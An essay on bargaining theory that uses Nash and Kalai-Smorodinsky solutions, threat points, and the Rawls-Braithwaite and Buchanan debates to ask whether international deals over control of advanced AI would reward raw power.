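# Disagreement Points and Threat Points: Does Bargaining over AI Control Reward Raw Power?

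## How a bargain depends on what happens if talks fail

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies parties who could all gain from an agreement but prefer different ones. Economists first developed it for cases such as a union negotiating with an employer, or a single buyer with a single seller. Political scientists have since applied it to wars and treaties, and philosophers to the terms of a just social contract. In most of this work, the terms of a deal depend on what each party would have if the talks failed.

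Suppose several countries negotiate over who will control a very advanced AI system and whose values it will serve. A country that could build the system alone loses less if the talks collapse, so under the standard theory it gets better terms. Critics who follow the philosopher John Rawls say that this reduces moral compromise to "might makes right". Defenders reply that moral argument, rather than power, can set the starting point of the bargain. Both sides assume a small amount of mathematics, and some of their dispute depends on details of it that are easy to miss.

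### The parts of a bargaining problem

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, introduces the theory with a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. They are negotiating the tariff the country will charge on European goods during accession. The bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains the pair of payoffs the two parties would get from each agreement they could reach. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they get if they reach no agreement, in which case the old tariff stays and the country does not join.

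The disagreement point is the only outcome that either party can bring about alone, by refusing to agree. The surplus is the amount by which an agreement raises the parties' total payoff above the sum of their disagreement payoffs. The Pareto frontier is the set of agreements in which neither party can be made better off without making the other worse off, and the parties bargain over where on that frontier to settle.

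The model includes only the feasible payoffs and the disagreement point, so two negotiations that share both count as the same problem, however different their histories. Kıbrıs notes that critics of the theory have objected to this. The omission of history matters for AI because a country's strong fallback enters the model only as a payoff, whether the country earned it by good engineering or got it by theft.

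Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give two reasons why the disagreement point is crucial. First, a party will not accept less than its disagreement payoff, which rules out some deals. Second, among the remaining deals, a party that stands to gain little from agreement is in the stronger position. The second reason is less obvious, and making it precise requires a theory of how parties choose among acceptable deals.

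### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash supplied the standard theory. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and are equally good at bargaining. Instead of modelling their offers, he wrote down conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet:

- The parties do not settle on a deal if another available deal would make both better off.
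- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same payoff.
- The outcome does not depend on the units in which one measures either party's payoff. Doubling all of one party's numbers, or adding ten to each, describes the same preferences and so changes nothing.
- If the parties would choose a certain deal from a large set, and some of the other deals then become unavailable, they still choose it. This condition usually goes by the name of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

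The only rule that satisfies all four is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If the payoffs from an agreement are u₁ and u₂ and the disagreement payoffs are d₁ and d₂, the parties maximise (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

The proof starts by rescaling the payoffs so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible deal can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree on a lottery between it and (1, 1), and some such lottery would have a product above 1, the maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose outer edge is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In that larger set, (1, 1) is the only answer that satisfies both symmetry and efficiency. Removing the extra deals leaves (1, 1) available, so by the fourth condition it is also the answer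 to the original problem.

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who own small items and have no money. Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat, and gets the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball as well, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56. The gains of 12 and 5 do not mean that Bill does better than Jack, because the two scales are arbitrary. When the parties can pay each other in money, and each values every extra dollar the same as the last, the rule gives both the same money profit.

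Nash restricted his 1950 theory to situations in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. In his example, Bill can refuse to trade with Jack, but he can't break Jack's knife. Nash's 1953 theory dropped this restriction and let the parties choose threats against each other. Much of what troubles people about bargaining over AI comes from allowing such threats.

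### The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule

The condition about unavailable deals has always been the disputed one. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule without it. Each party's largest possible gain is the most it could gain from any deal that the other would still accept. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement that gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

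Kalai and Smorodinsky replace Nash's fourth condition with monotonicity. If new deals become available and the most that one party could hope for stays the same, the other party should not end up worse off. The Nash solution can violate this condition. Suppose that failure gives both parties 0, and that they can agree on payoffs of (0, 100), (75, 75) or (100, 0), or on any lottery among these. Both rules choose (75, 75). Then a deal worth (100, 70) becomes available. The most that either party could hope for is still 100, and the second party's options have only improved. But the Nash solution moves to (100, 70), which leaves the second party worse off by 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (77, 77).

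Kıbrıs compares the two rules in a less contrived example, accession talks over a tariff scaled from 0 to 1. If both parties' payoffs are linear in the tariff, both rules set it at 0.5. If the candidate country is risk-averse, with a payoff equal to the square root of the tariff, the Nash solution falls to 0.33 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to 0.38. The candidate does worse under both rules because a party that fears ending up with nothing is easier to bargain with, even when the two disagreement payoffs are equal.

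### A hundred units of influence

Suppose countries A and B are bargaining over how to divide 100 units of influence over an AI system they would build together. The units could be votes on a governing board, or weight in deciding which values the system serves. Suppose also that each country's payoff is the number of units it holds. This is a strong assumption, since it makes a country indifferent between 50 units for certain and a coin toss for all 100 or none, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

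If neither country can build anything alone, both get 0 when talks fail. The Nash product is then x(100 − x), where x is A's share. It is largest at x = 50, so the Nash solution is a 50/50 split. Each country could get at most 100, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also gives 50/50.

Now suppose that A can build the system alone. If the talks fail, A ends up with the equivalent of 60 units and B with 10. Agreement still adds a surplus of 30. Under the Nash solution, each country gains 15 over its fallback, so A gets 75 and B gets 25. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the same split. A could get at most 90 from a deal and B at most 40, so each could gain at most 30, and the rule gives each half of that.

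A general formula lies behind these numbers. Write dA and dB for the disagreement payoffs. The Nash solution maximises

(x − dA)(100 − x − dB).

The two factors always add up to the surplus, 100 − dA − dB. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so x − dA = 100 − x − dB, and therefore

A's share = (100 + dA − dB) / 2.

Only the difference between the two disagreement payoffs matters, so lowering the other side's payoff helps exactly as much as raising one's own by the same amount. A's share rises from 75 to 80 if it raises its own disagreement payoff from 60 to 70 or cuts B's from 10 to 0. A country that cannot build AI at all would also get 75 if it could leave B at −50 when talks fail.

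A country can even gain by committing to damage itself if talks fail. Suppose A commits to a response that, if talks fail, would leave A with 50 instead of 60 and B with −20 instead of 10. A's share of the bargain rises to 85. Any such commitment helps A as long as it would hurt B more than A. The better terms that a party gets this way are its threat advantage. A disagreement point is called a threat point when the parties choose it strategically, by committing to what they will do to each other.

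### Prediction or recommendation

Any bargaining rule can be read as a description of what negotiators do or as advice from an arbitrator, as Kıbrıs points out. The 75/25 split could therefore be what A and B will agree on or what they ought to agree on. Nash mostly meant his solution as a description, although he also wrote of it as a fair bargain.

The game theorist Ken Binmore held in *Social Contract II* (1988) that the Nash solution has no merit as an ethical concept. An ethical judgement about a division has to compare one person's gains with another's, which Nash's condition about units rules out. Binmore likened the solution to 2 + 2 = 4, where one may dislike the answer but the only issue is whether it is accurate.

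If Binmore is right, the complaint that 75/25 rewards power is an objection to presenting the formula's forecast as a fair settlement, not to the forecast itself. That seems the better way to put the objection, though it leaves open whether a rule of this form could be fair if moral argument set the disagreement point. A disagreement point set this way is called a normative baseline, and it need not match what would actually happen if talks failed.

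### What B would have had without A

One candidate for a fairer starting point is what each party would have if the other were absent, which Mohseni (2026) calls the no-interaction baseline in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. This baseline is easy to confuse with the disagreement point, but when one party can harm the other, the weaker party's disagreement payoff can fall below it. Mohseni writes about humans and AI systems, but the point also applies to countries.

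Suppose B would receive 30 units if A had no AI programme, but only 10 if A ran its programme without an agreement. A offers a deal that gives B 25. B signs because 25 is better than 10, and no other deal would make both countries better off. B is still 5 units worse off than if A had no programme. A bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement payoff, which for B is 10, so a weaker party can consent to an efficient deal without having gained from the relationship.

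### Bargaining weights

Power can also enter by a route that leaves the disagreement point alone. If one drops Nash's symmetry condition and keeps the others, the result is a family of weighted rules, in which each party's gain carries an exponent. These exponents are bargaining weights. If A's weight is w and B's is 1 − w, the parties maximise (x − dA)^w (100 − x − dB)^(1−w), and the solution is

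A's share = dA + w(100 − dA − dB).

With equal weights, this is the same as the earlier formula. If the disagreement point is (0, 0) and A's weight is three quarters, A gets 75. A 75/25 split can therefore come either from A's ability to build alone or from a heavier weight without that ability, and nobody can tell which from the split alone.

In the model Binmore favours, the weights reflect patience. A party's weight is inversely proportional to the rate at which it discounts the future, so if B discounts at 6 per cent a year and A at 2 per cent, A's weight is three times B's. Binmore rejects the idea that the weights measure negotiating skill, because the theory already assumes that both parties bargain as well as possible. Mohseni uses the weight more loosely, for any advantage that the disagreement point does not capture, such as patience, commitment or speed of action.

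This bears on the defenders' reply to Rawls's followers. Suppose everyone persuades A to bargain as if it could not build alone, so that the disagreement point is (0, 0). If A is three times as patient as B, it still gets 75, because a fair starting point doesn't change the weights. But the weights apply only to the surplus. With fallbacks of 60 and 10, even the most extreme weights can only move A's share between 60 and 90.

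### Stalemate and exit

So far, "if talks fail" has meant either that the parties stay at the table without agreeing or that one of them leaves for good. The difference matters a great deal. Explaining why requires a model of the talks themselves, which Ariel Rubinstein provided in 1982.

In Rubinstein's model, the parties take turns making offers, and the prize loses value with each round of delay. Suppose a prize received one round later is worth only 90 per cent as much. A makes the first offer, and B accepts if it is at least as good as waiting a round and making its own. If the party making the offer can expect M out of 100, the other must get 0.9M, so M + 0.9M = 100 and the first mover gets about 53. If the prize loses only 1 per cent of its value each round, the first mover gets 50.25. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches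 50/50.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected this model to Nash's. They considered two reasons parties might have to settle, impatience and the fear that talks will break down, and showed that under either one the outcome approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small. They also showed where to put the disagreement point, which matters for a country that can go alone. When impatience drives the parties, the disagreement point is what they get while the talks drag on. An outside option, which is what a party gets by leaving for good, only sets a floor under that party's share.

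In the case of A and B, suppose that stalemate gives (0, 0), because neither has a working system while they argue, and that A can leave and build alone. If leaving is worth 40 to A, the split stays at 50/50. A can expect 50 by staying, so B has no reason to believe a threat to leave. If leaving is worth 60, B has to offer 60 but no more, because A gains nothing by leaving once it is offered 60. The result is 60/40, whereas the earlier calculation gave 75/25.

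Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, distinguish exit and endless impasse from a third kind of failure, in which an outside event that neither party chooses, such as a change of government, ends the talks. If this risk matters much more to the parties than delay, the breakdown payoffs become the disagreement point. So if a breakdown would leave A building alone, with payoffs of (60, 10), the split is again 75/25. When risk and delay both matter, the effective disagreement point lies between (0, 0) and (60, 10). It is halfway between them if the yearly chance of breakdown equals the rate at which both parties discount a year's delay, and A then gets 62.5.

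Economists have often overlooked these distinctions. Binmore complains that studies of wage negotiations traditionally use the exit payoffs as the disagreement point, when they should use each side's position during a strike. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, makes the same complaint about legal scholarship. He tests whether an alternative belongs in the disagreement point by asking if a party can enjoy it and still come back to make a deal. A homeowner can do this by living in the house while haggling with a buyer, but not by selling it to someone else.

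Wickelgren's main example is a miner who has promised to restore the topsoil on a farmer's land. The work would cost the miner $30,000 and is worth only $8,000 to the farmer, so both would gain if the miner paid to be released from the promise. If restoration is the disagreement point and the two split the $22,000 surplus evenly, the farmer gets $19,000. Wickelgren argues that the farmer would get only $8,000, because once the soil is restored the farmer has nothing left to sell, so the miner can offer $8,000 and has no reason to raise it. A coal seller with a long-running supply contract is in a better position, because if a court enforces the contract, the seller keeps earning profits every month while it negotiates an end to it. Splitting the difference is the right calculation in that case.

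Laboratory experiments have tested the outside-option result against splitting the difference, but there are also theoretical reasons to doubt it. The result assumes that a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. Binmore and colleagues report that if a party can instead leave as soon as the other has refused its own offer, there are several equilibria, and in some of them a party can credibly threaten that its offer is final. They also found it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, using a somewhat different model, reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options.

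Adding more parties creates further problems for the outside option principle. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* considers a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. If one values the good at 100 and the other at 60, the principle implies a price of 60, which is the result when players ignore past moves that no longer affect what is at stake. If their strategies can depend on the history of the talks, the seller might get any price from 50 to 100. Some work on larger groups does keep the idea of a floor. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra 2024), what a subgroup could get by acting together limits the possible deals, but does not enter the product of gains as a disagreement payoff does.

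### A state that can build alone

Whether the 75 or the 60 applies to a state that can build AI alone depends on what happens to the talks once it starts building. If A can run its own system, draw influence from it year after year, and still sign a deal with B later, going alone is like the coal contract, and its payoffs belong in the disagreement point. But A's programme might instead give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others. B would then have nothing left to offer, and going alone would be more like restoring the topsoil.

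The table below compares the two cases with equal weights. It assumes that B gets 10 if A goes alone, and that in the exit case a stalemate gives (0, 0).

| What going alone is worth to A | A's share if talks can continue meanwhile | A's share if going alone ends the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 65 | 50 |
| 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 75 | 60 |
| 80 | 85 | 80 |

The gap is widest when going alone has a middling value and almost closes when it is worth nearly everything. So the choice of model matters most for a state with a real but not overwhelming lead, which is probably also the state most likely to negotiate. An actual programme may well combine features of both models. In its early years it yields little influence while talks drag on, so a stalemate is close to (0, 0) and building alone matters mainly as a way to leave the talks later. A finished system that gives A a large but limited lead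 would keep benefiting A during the negotiations.

Threats also work differently in the two cases. If talks can continue while A builds, A gains by making B's fallback worse. Lowering it from 10 to −10 raises A's share from 75 to 85. If going alone ends the talks, the same damage gains A nothing, because B is already offering 60 to keep A from leaving and A is no more willing to leave than before.

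## Two musicians and Rawls's objection to threat advantage

The complaint that bargaining theory rewards threats is much older than the worry about AI. It began with a case that the philosopher Richard Braithwaite presented in his inaugural lecture at Cambridge in December 1954. Two bachelors, Luke and Matthew, live in adjoining flats. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. Each can hear anything louder than conversation in the other's flat, and both have the same hour free each day. *The Calculus of Happiness* (1955), a review in The Spectator, gives these last two details but swaps the two men's instruments.

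Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, advised the two men on how to share their evenings fairly. He wanted to answer the complaint that moral philosophers have nothing to offer on practical problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), he was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem in ethics.

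### Noise and silence

The payoffs below come from the same encyclopedia article, which follows a version by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Each man's scale runs from 0 for his worst outcome to 1 for his best.

| What happens that evening | Luke's payoff | Matthew's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |

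The numbers in between reflect how each man would gamble. Luke's 1/2 means he is indifferent between an evening of listening to Matthew and a coin toss between playing alone and both playing at once. The Spectator's reviewer doubted that the two men could supply such numbers, since they cannot predict their own whims.

Both men most want to play alone, and their second choice is to listen to the other play. Luke would rather have silence than both playing at once, but Matthew would not. Braithwaite assumed that both would play if they reached no agreement. That is Luke's worst outcome but not Matthew's, so Matthew has the threat advantage.

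### Braithwaite's division

Suppose Luke plays on a fraction p of the evenings and Matthew plays on the rest. Luke's average payoff is then 1/2 + p/2 and Matthew's is 1 − 7p/9. Compared with both men playing every evening, Luke gains (1 + p)/2 and Matthew gains (8 − 7p)/9.

Braithwaite wanted these gains to be equal. That requires a common unit, because the two scales are arbitrary, and he looked for one in the game. Each man can guarantee himself an average payoff, whatever the other does, by playing on a random selection of evenings. Luke can guarantee 3/8 by playing one evening in four, and Matthew can guarantee 1/5 by playing one evening in five. Luke can also hold Matthew down to 1/5 by playing nine evenings in ten, and Matthew can hold Luke down to 3/8 by playing five in eight.

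Now suppose that Matthew sticks to his cautious strategy while Luke switches from caution to holding Matthew down. Luke's payoff rises by about 0.368. If Matthew makes the same switch while Luke stays cautious, Matthew's payoff rises by about 0.307. Braithwaite counted these two improvements as equal, which makes a point on Luke's scale worth 5/6 of a point on Matthew's. Equal gains then require

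(5/6)(1 + p)/2 = (8 − 7p)/9,

and so p = 17/43. Out of every 43 evenings, Luke plays on 17 and Matthew on 26.

The common unit is probably the weakest step in Braithwaite's argument. He defended it mainly with geometrical arguments about a parabola, and it is hard to see why these should persuade a pianist who gets nine fewer evenings than his neighbour.

The disagreement point matters just as much. If the two men would sit in silence when talks failed, the same method with the same unit would give Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17, exactly reversing their shares. Matthew's whole lead therefore comes from assuming that failed talks end in noise. Silence is no more neutral than noise as a disagreement point, since it would put Luke ahead only because he minds silence less than Matthew does.

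### Choosing the threats

Braithwaite took the noise as given. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) had already explained how two parties could choose such an outcome. In his model, each party first commits to a threat, and then makes a demand knowing both threats. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for. If not, they have to carry out their threats. The pair of threats fixes the threat point, and the Nash solution divides the gains over it.

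Each musician can threaten to play or to keep quiet. If both threaten to play, the Nash solution gives Luke 1/14 of the evenings. If both threaten silence, Luke gets 13/42, or about 31 per cent. If only one threatens to play, he would have his best outcome even if talks failed, so he gets every evening. Matthew therefore does better by threatening to play, whatever Luke does. Luke must then choose between 1/14 and nothing, so he threatens to play as well. Nash's theory leads to the disagreement point that Braithwaite assumed, but it gives Luke only one evening a fortnight.

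The Nash solution is so much harsher because it maximizes the product of the two men's gains, so proportional changes in those gains matter. Giving Luke all the evenings instead of none would double his gain over noise, from 1/2 to 1, but would cut Matthew's to an eighth of its size, from 8/9 to 1/9. Luke already does fairly well from listening, and under Nash's rule this counts against him.

The choice of rule and the choice of disagreement point have separate effects on Luke's share:

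| Rule | Luke's share if failure means noise | Luke's share if failure means silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 7% | 31% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 36% | 44% |
| Braithwaite's equal gains | 40% | 60% |

Matthew's threat advantage explains only part of Luke's poor result under the Nash solution. Luke would get less than a third of the evenings even if silence were the disagreement point.

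Nash's theory also requires something to bind the two men to their threats. If Matthew plays, Luke gets 1/2 by keeping quiet and 0 by playing too. Matthew would also rather keep quiet if Luke plays, but playing too would lower his payoff by only 1/9. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give Nash's solution a firmer basis and extend the reasoning to parties who deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off setting.

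### "To each according to his threat advantage"

Rawls (1958) attacked Braithwaite's solution in a long footnote to *Justice as Fairness*. He traced Matthew's 26 evenings to the single fact that Matthew prefers noise to silence and Luke does not. He then changed the example so that Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays his violin sonatas. Matthew now has everything he wants even if the talks fail, so any limit on his drumming would leave him worse off. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would be fair for him to drum whenever he liked. Rawls concluded that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness."

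Rawls argued that nobody can explain fairness by starting from a particular dispute and taking the parties' preferences and relative positions as given. He proposed that people first settle the principles for judging complaints about their shared institutions, knowing that these principles will bind them later in circumstances they cannot foresee. Each person therefore thinks about the principles as though an enemy were going to assign him his place. A trumpeter who might one day be the neighbour who cannot bear noise has little reason to propose giving the evenings to whoever minds noise least.

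In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls repeated the footnote's argument and specified that what was missing was a morally acceptable status quo, which comes close to asking for a normative baseline. His remedy was the original position, an imagined choice of principles by people who do not know their own talents or place in society. He credited J. R. Lucas, who had criticised Braithwaite in *Moralists and Gamesmen* (1959). In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls broadened the objection. He listed threat advantage with political power, wealth and native endowments as things that cannot be the basis of political justice, in a passage that Otsuka discusses in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025).

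Amartya Sen had made a related criticism of the Nash solution in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). When jobs are scarce, workers may accept terrible wages because they would otherwise starve. Sen argued that their agreement doesn't make the outcome good, even if both sides gain equally. Suppose a job produces 100 units of income, the worker would have 0 without it, and the employer could get 60 some other way. An equal split of the surplus gives the worker 20 and the employer 80. Both gain 20, but the worker is still poor because they had no other income to fall back on.

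Sen's employer need not have threatened anyone and may not have caused the worker's poverty. Rawls's drummer isn't making a threat either, since he would drum in any case. The objection therefore covers deliberate threats and also the advantage of a country that would do well without a deal while another badly needs one.

### Is the advantage arbitrary?

One part of the objection is that Matthew has done nothing to deserve his nine extra evenings. He happens to dislike silence more than noise, and it is hard to see why this should entitle him to play more often. The objection seems right in his case, but it is less clear that it applies to every strong fallback. A country might have a strong fallback because it invested in research for decades, or a worker might have one because she lived frugally and saved. Rawls's broader claim in the *Restatement* covers such cases only if the talents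 and circumstances behind them are also a matter of luck.

A sceptic can also question whether any baseline avoids arbitrariness. Anyone who says that an agreement is fair only if neither party is in a weak bargaining position needs a standard for how strong each party should be. The fair outcome may then follow from that standard and not depend on the bargaining. An equal split of the evenings, which would give Luke an average payoff of 0.75 and Matthew 0.61, has the same problem. One can defend it by saying that neighbours should share opportunities to play regardless of how much each enjoys them, but that is a moral premise, not a result of the theory.

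Rawls accepts that he needs such a premise. *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited* (Fisher and McClennen 2011) reconstructs one of his arguments in two stages. First, because differences in talent and endowment are morally arbitrary, the initial distribution should be equal. Second, if some unequal distribution would make everyone better off, it would be irrational to insist on equality, so the parties should move to the most equal of the efficient distributions. Fisher and McClennen attribute the choice of that distribution to rational cooperation, not to bargaining from threat advantage.

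The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that the two stages conflict. If luck in talent can't justify inequality at the start, it is odd to accept inequality from the same luck at the end. Fisher and McClennen reply that it would still be irrational to prefer the equal distribution when everyone could do better. This explains why the parties would accept inequality, but it doesn't fully answer Cohen, who can ask why the talented need extra pay before they will do the work that benefits everyone.

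Otsuka finds a different gap. Rawls measures mutual advantage from equal division rather than from people's existing positions in an unjust society, but many outcomes are better for everyone than equal division. Suppose that equal division requires taxes so high that the less advantaged and more advantaged groups each end up with only 10. A lower tax rate gives the less advantaged 20 and the more advantaged 30, and a still lower rate gives them 18 and 45. Rawls's difference principle, which favours the least advantaged, selects 20 and 30. But both groups also prefer 18 and 45 to equal division.

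Rawls argued for stopping at 20 and 30 because it is the first efficient outcome reached by starting from equality and gradually lowering taxes. After that, one group can gain only if the other loses. Otsuka objects that nothing justifies taking the outcomes in this order. One could first compare equal division with 18 and 45, and then see that the more advantaged group would lose 15 in a move from 18 and 45 to 20 and 30. Otsuka still defends the difference principle, but on the ground that it matters morally whether particular people are worse off than they could have been.

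If this is right, a fair starting point doesn't settle the terms. In the musicians' table, too, Luke's share ranges from 31 to 60 per cent depending on the rule, even with one agreed disagreement point. The charge of arbitrariness is a good reason not to call Matthew's 26 evenings fair, but a defender of a normative baseline still has to say how the parties should divide the gains over that baseline.

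### Does mutual advantage require terms that reflect power?

Many social contract theorists, from Thomas Hobbes to David Gauthier, treat morality as a way for self-interested people to gain from cooperation. They argue that if everyone is to gain, the terms have to take account of what each party could get without the agreement. On this view, the burden of proof is on Rawlsians, who hold that fair institutions work to everyone's advantage but must also cancel out differences in bargaining power. It isn't obvious that institutions can do both.

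The payoffs in Braithwaite's case suggest that this reply proves less than it seems to. Both men would prefer any division of the evenings to constant noise. Even if Luke played every night, Matthew would get 2/9, compared with 1/9 under constant noise. Mutual advantage therefore permits giving Matthew 26 evenings, 17, or none at all. The drummer, by contrast, already has the most he can get, so no agreement that restricts him could be to his advantage.

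A country that can build AI alone usually falls somewhere in between. With the earlier fallbacks of 60 and 10, country A has no self-interested reason to accept an equal split, but both countries gain from any deal that gives A between 60 and 90. The claim that AI compromises must follow power is correct about the lower limit of 60, but it doesn't establish that A should get 75. That also requires a reason to divide the surplus equally on top of unequal fallbacks, and mutual advantage alone doesn't provide one.

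Another reply is that people routinely tolerate the influence of bargaining power. Wages, house prices and out-of-court settlements all depend on who can more easily wait or walk away, and few people think every such deal is unjust. Binmore (2006) observes that even judgements of fairness depend partly on social rank. His example is a poor relative at an eighteenth-century dinner table, who would have been in trouble for taking too much of his favourite dish.

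Binmore's example shows what people have accepted as fair, but they may have accepted it because the powerful taught them to. The point about wages and prices is harder to dismiss, though Rawls had an answer to it in 1958. He argued that one should judge a system of practices as a whole and not demand that each transaction within it be just in isolation. A hard-fought wage deal could be acceptable in a society with fair labour laws and open access to jobs, because the background rules limit what the employer can exploit. This answer helps much less when the parties are negotiating the background rules themselves. An agreement on who controls advanced AI could well set such rules, since it might determine the terms of most later bargains.

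### A truce or a justification

Rawls's second objection is to the kind of agreement that threats produce. In the 1958 article, he contrasted his view with one he traced to the Greek Sophists, in which justice is a pact between egoists who would dominate each other if they could. Such a pact is stable only while the balance of power lasts.

Suppose Luke buys earplugs, which raise his payoff from joint noise from 0 to 1/4 and change nothing else. Under the Nash solution, his share rises from 2 evenings in 28 to 9, though the only change in his claim to them is that he is harder to hurt. If the original schedule rested only on what each man could do to the other, Luke now has good reason to reopen it.

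Rawls thought that an agreement people accept as fair has an extra source of stability, which he called the duty of fair play. People who knowingly take the benefits of a fair practice owe it to the others to follow the rules when their own turn comes, even when this disadvantages them. Luke has no such duty if he accepted his one evening a fortnight only because the alternative was worse, and if even Matthew would concede that the terms were unjust. He may still comply out of prudence.

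Still, the truce is worth having for Luke, whose average payoff is about 0.54 under the Nash solution and 0 under constant noise. Fairer terms would not necessarily last longer, either. If the two men split the evenings equally but Matthew could still make Luke's life miserable while losing little himself, the schedule would depend on Matthew's willingness to keep to it. Rawls's 1958 account largely avoids this problem because it assumes parties equal enough in power that none can normally dominate the others. That assumption is very doubtful when one country can build a decisive technology alone.

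In *Bargaining and Compromise*, Luban (1985) finds it a hard philosophical problem to assess lopsided settlements that end a conflict, and admits to having no solution. I think it would be hasty to conclude that the weaker party should have refused such a settlement because it was unjust.

### Forecasts and arbitration

The third complaint is that Braithwaite confused what two bargainers would do with what an arbitrator should tell them to do. Rawls objected to using game theory, without further moral assumptions, to analyse fairness. He did not object to it as mathematics, or as an account of how rational and amoral egoists might behave.

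The reply that bargaining theory only predicts therefore works much better as a defence of Nash than of Braithwaite, who explicitly offered arbitration between the neighbours. Later social contract theorists have also gone beyond prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry, *Game theory and Ethics* (2004), sets out the steps that many of them follow. They try to show that rational agents in an idealised bargain would agree on one particular distribution, work out what it is, and then conclude that it is just. Rawls's footnote puts the last step in doubt. In *Theories of Justice*, Barry likewise separates bargaining from arbitration when he discusses the musicians, and asks what exactly is wrong with threat advantage. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 127*, Barry holds that an agreement reached from unequal starting positions cannot define justice,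 and that what matters is whether anyone, from a position of moral equality, would have reason to reject its principles.

The figure of one evening a fortnight is uncertain even as a forecast, because the outcome depends on the rules of the negotiation as well as the payoffs. If Luke could make a single final offer, he could demand nearly every evening, because Matthew would still rather listen to him than endure constant noise. If Matthew could make the final offer, Luke would get almost no evenings. Anyone who defends the figure as a prediction rather than as a fair division must therefore show that the parties would negotiate as Nash assumed.

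The two roles are not completely separate, because the musicians have to agree to the arbitration. If Matthew expects to get 13 evenings in 14 by bargaining, he has no selfish reason to accept Braithwaite's division, which would give him only 26 in 43 and lower his average payoff from about 0.94 to 0.69. So although Rawls attacked Braithwaite's division for rewarding threats, it is much more generous to Luke than the Nash forecast. Matthew would accept it only if he had some motive besides self-interest or some outside authority made him. Otherwise the arbitrator would have to give Matthew nearly what he could get by bargaining, and his power to refuse arbitration would restore his threat advantage.

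## Masters and slaves: bargaining from a starting point without coercion

Luke and Matthew can annoy each other, but neither can seize what the other has. The choice of disagreement point matters more when one party already lives off the other by force. The economist James Buchanan used slavery to show what people might agree to when they start with very unequal strength. The philosopher David Gauthier considered masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves will keep serving them. Buchanan and Gauthier disagreed about where such a bargain should start.

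### Freedom in exchange for service

Suppose the masters and the slaves would each have 10 if they had never met. Under slavery, the masters have 16 and the slaves have 2. The total is only 18 because guards cost money and people work badly when they are forced to. If the two groups cooperated freely, they would produce 30.

A master who knows some bargaining theory might therefore propose to end the coercion. Agreement produces 12 more than slavery does, and splitting that surplus equally gives the masters 22 and the slaves 8. The slaves have good reason to accept, since they get only 2 under slavery, but they would have had 10 without the masters.

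If the two groups bargained from (10, 10) instead, the surplus would be 10 and each would end up with 15. Both deals are efficient and divide the same total, so the slaves lose the seven units that the masters gain by starting from slavery. Slavery raises the masters' fallback by 6 and lowers the slaves' by 8, and half of each change is added to the masters' final payoff. The harm to the slaves therefore adds 4 units to that payoff, while the masters' own profit from slavery adds 3.

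### Buchanan's natural equilibrium

*Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of Buchanan's *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), starts with two people on separate islands, each living on what they produce. Buchanan then puts them on the same island, without any law. Each can now gain by stealing from the other, so they divide their efforts between growing food, guarding it and stealing, until neither can do better by changing that division alone. Buchanan called the result the natural equilibrium and held that people have no basis for making contracts until they reach it.

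Their first contract would be to disarm, since both waste effort on guarding and stealing. If both would also do better by keeping exactly what they grow, Buchanan thought they might well settle on that, because the rule is simple and avoids a lot of haggling. Suppose lawlessness gave one party 8 and the other 7, and each would have 10 if neither stole. Two people this evenly matched could agree not to steal without any moral premise.

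Someone who farms badly but steals well may prefer lawlessness. Buchanan argued that such a person would respect property only after receiving a transfer of goods. He thought the disarmament contract might resemble slavery when the difference in strength is very large. The weak would produce for the strong and keep a little more than bare subsistence.

Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, stresses that Buchanan was explaining such arrangements, not justifying them. The political theorist Carole Pateman had objected that without prior equality, Buchanan's contract creates a society of masters and slaves. Meadowcroft replies that Buchanan meant to show that the outcome depends on the starting point in this way.

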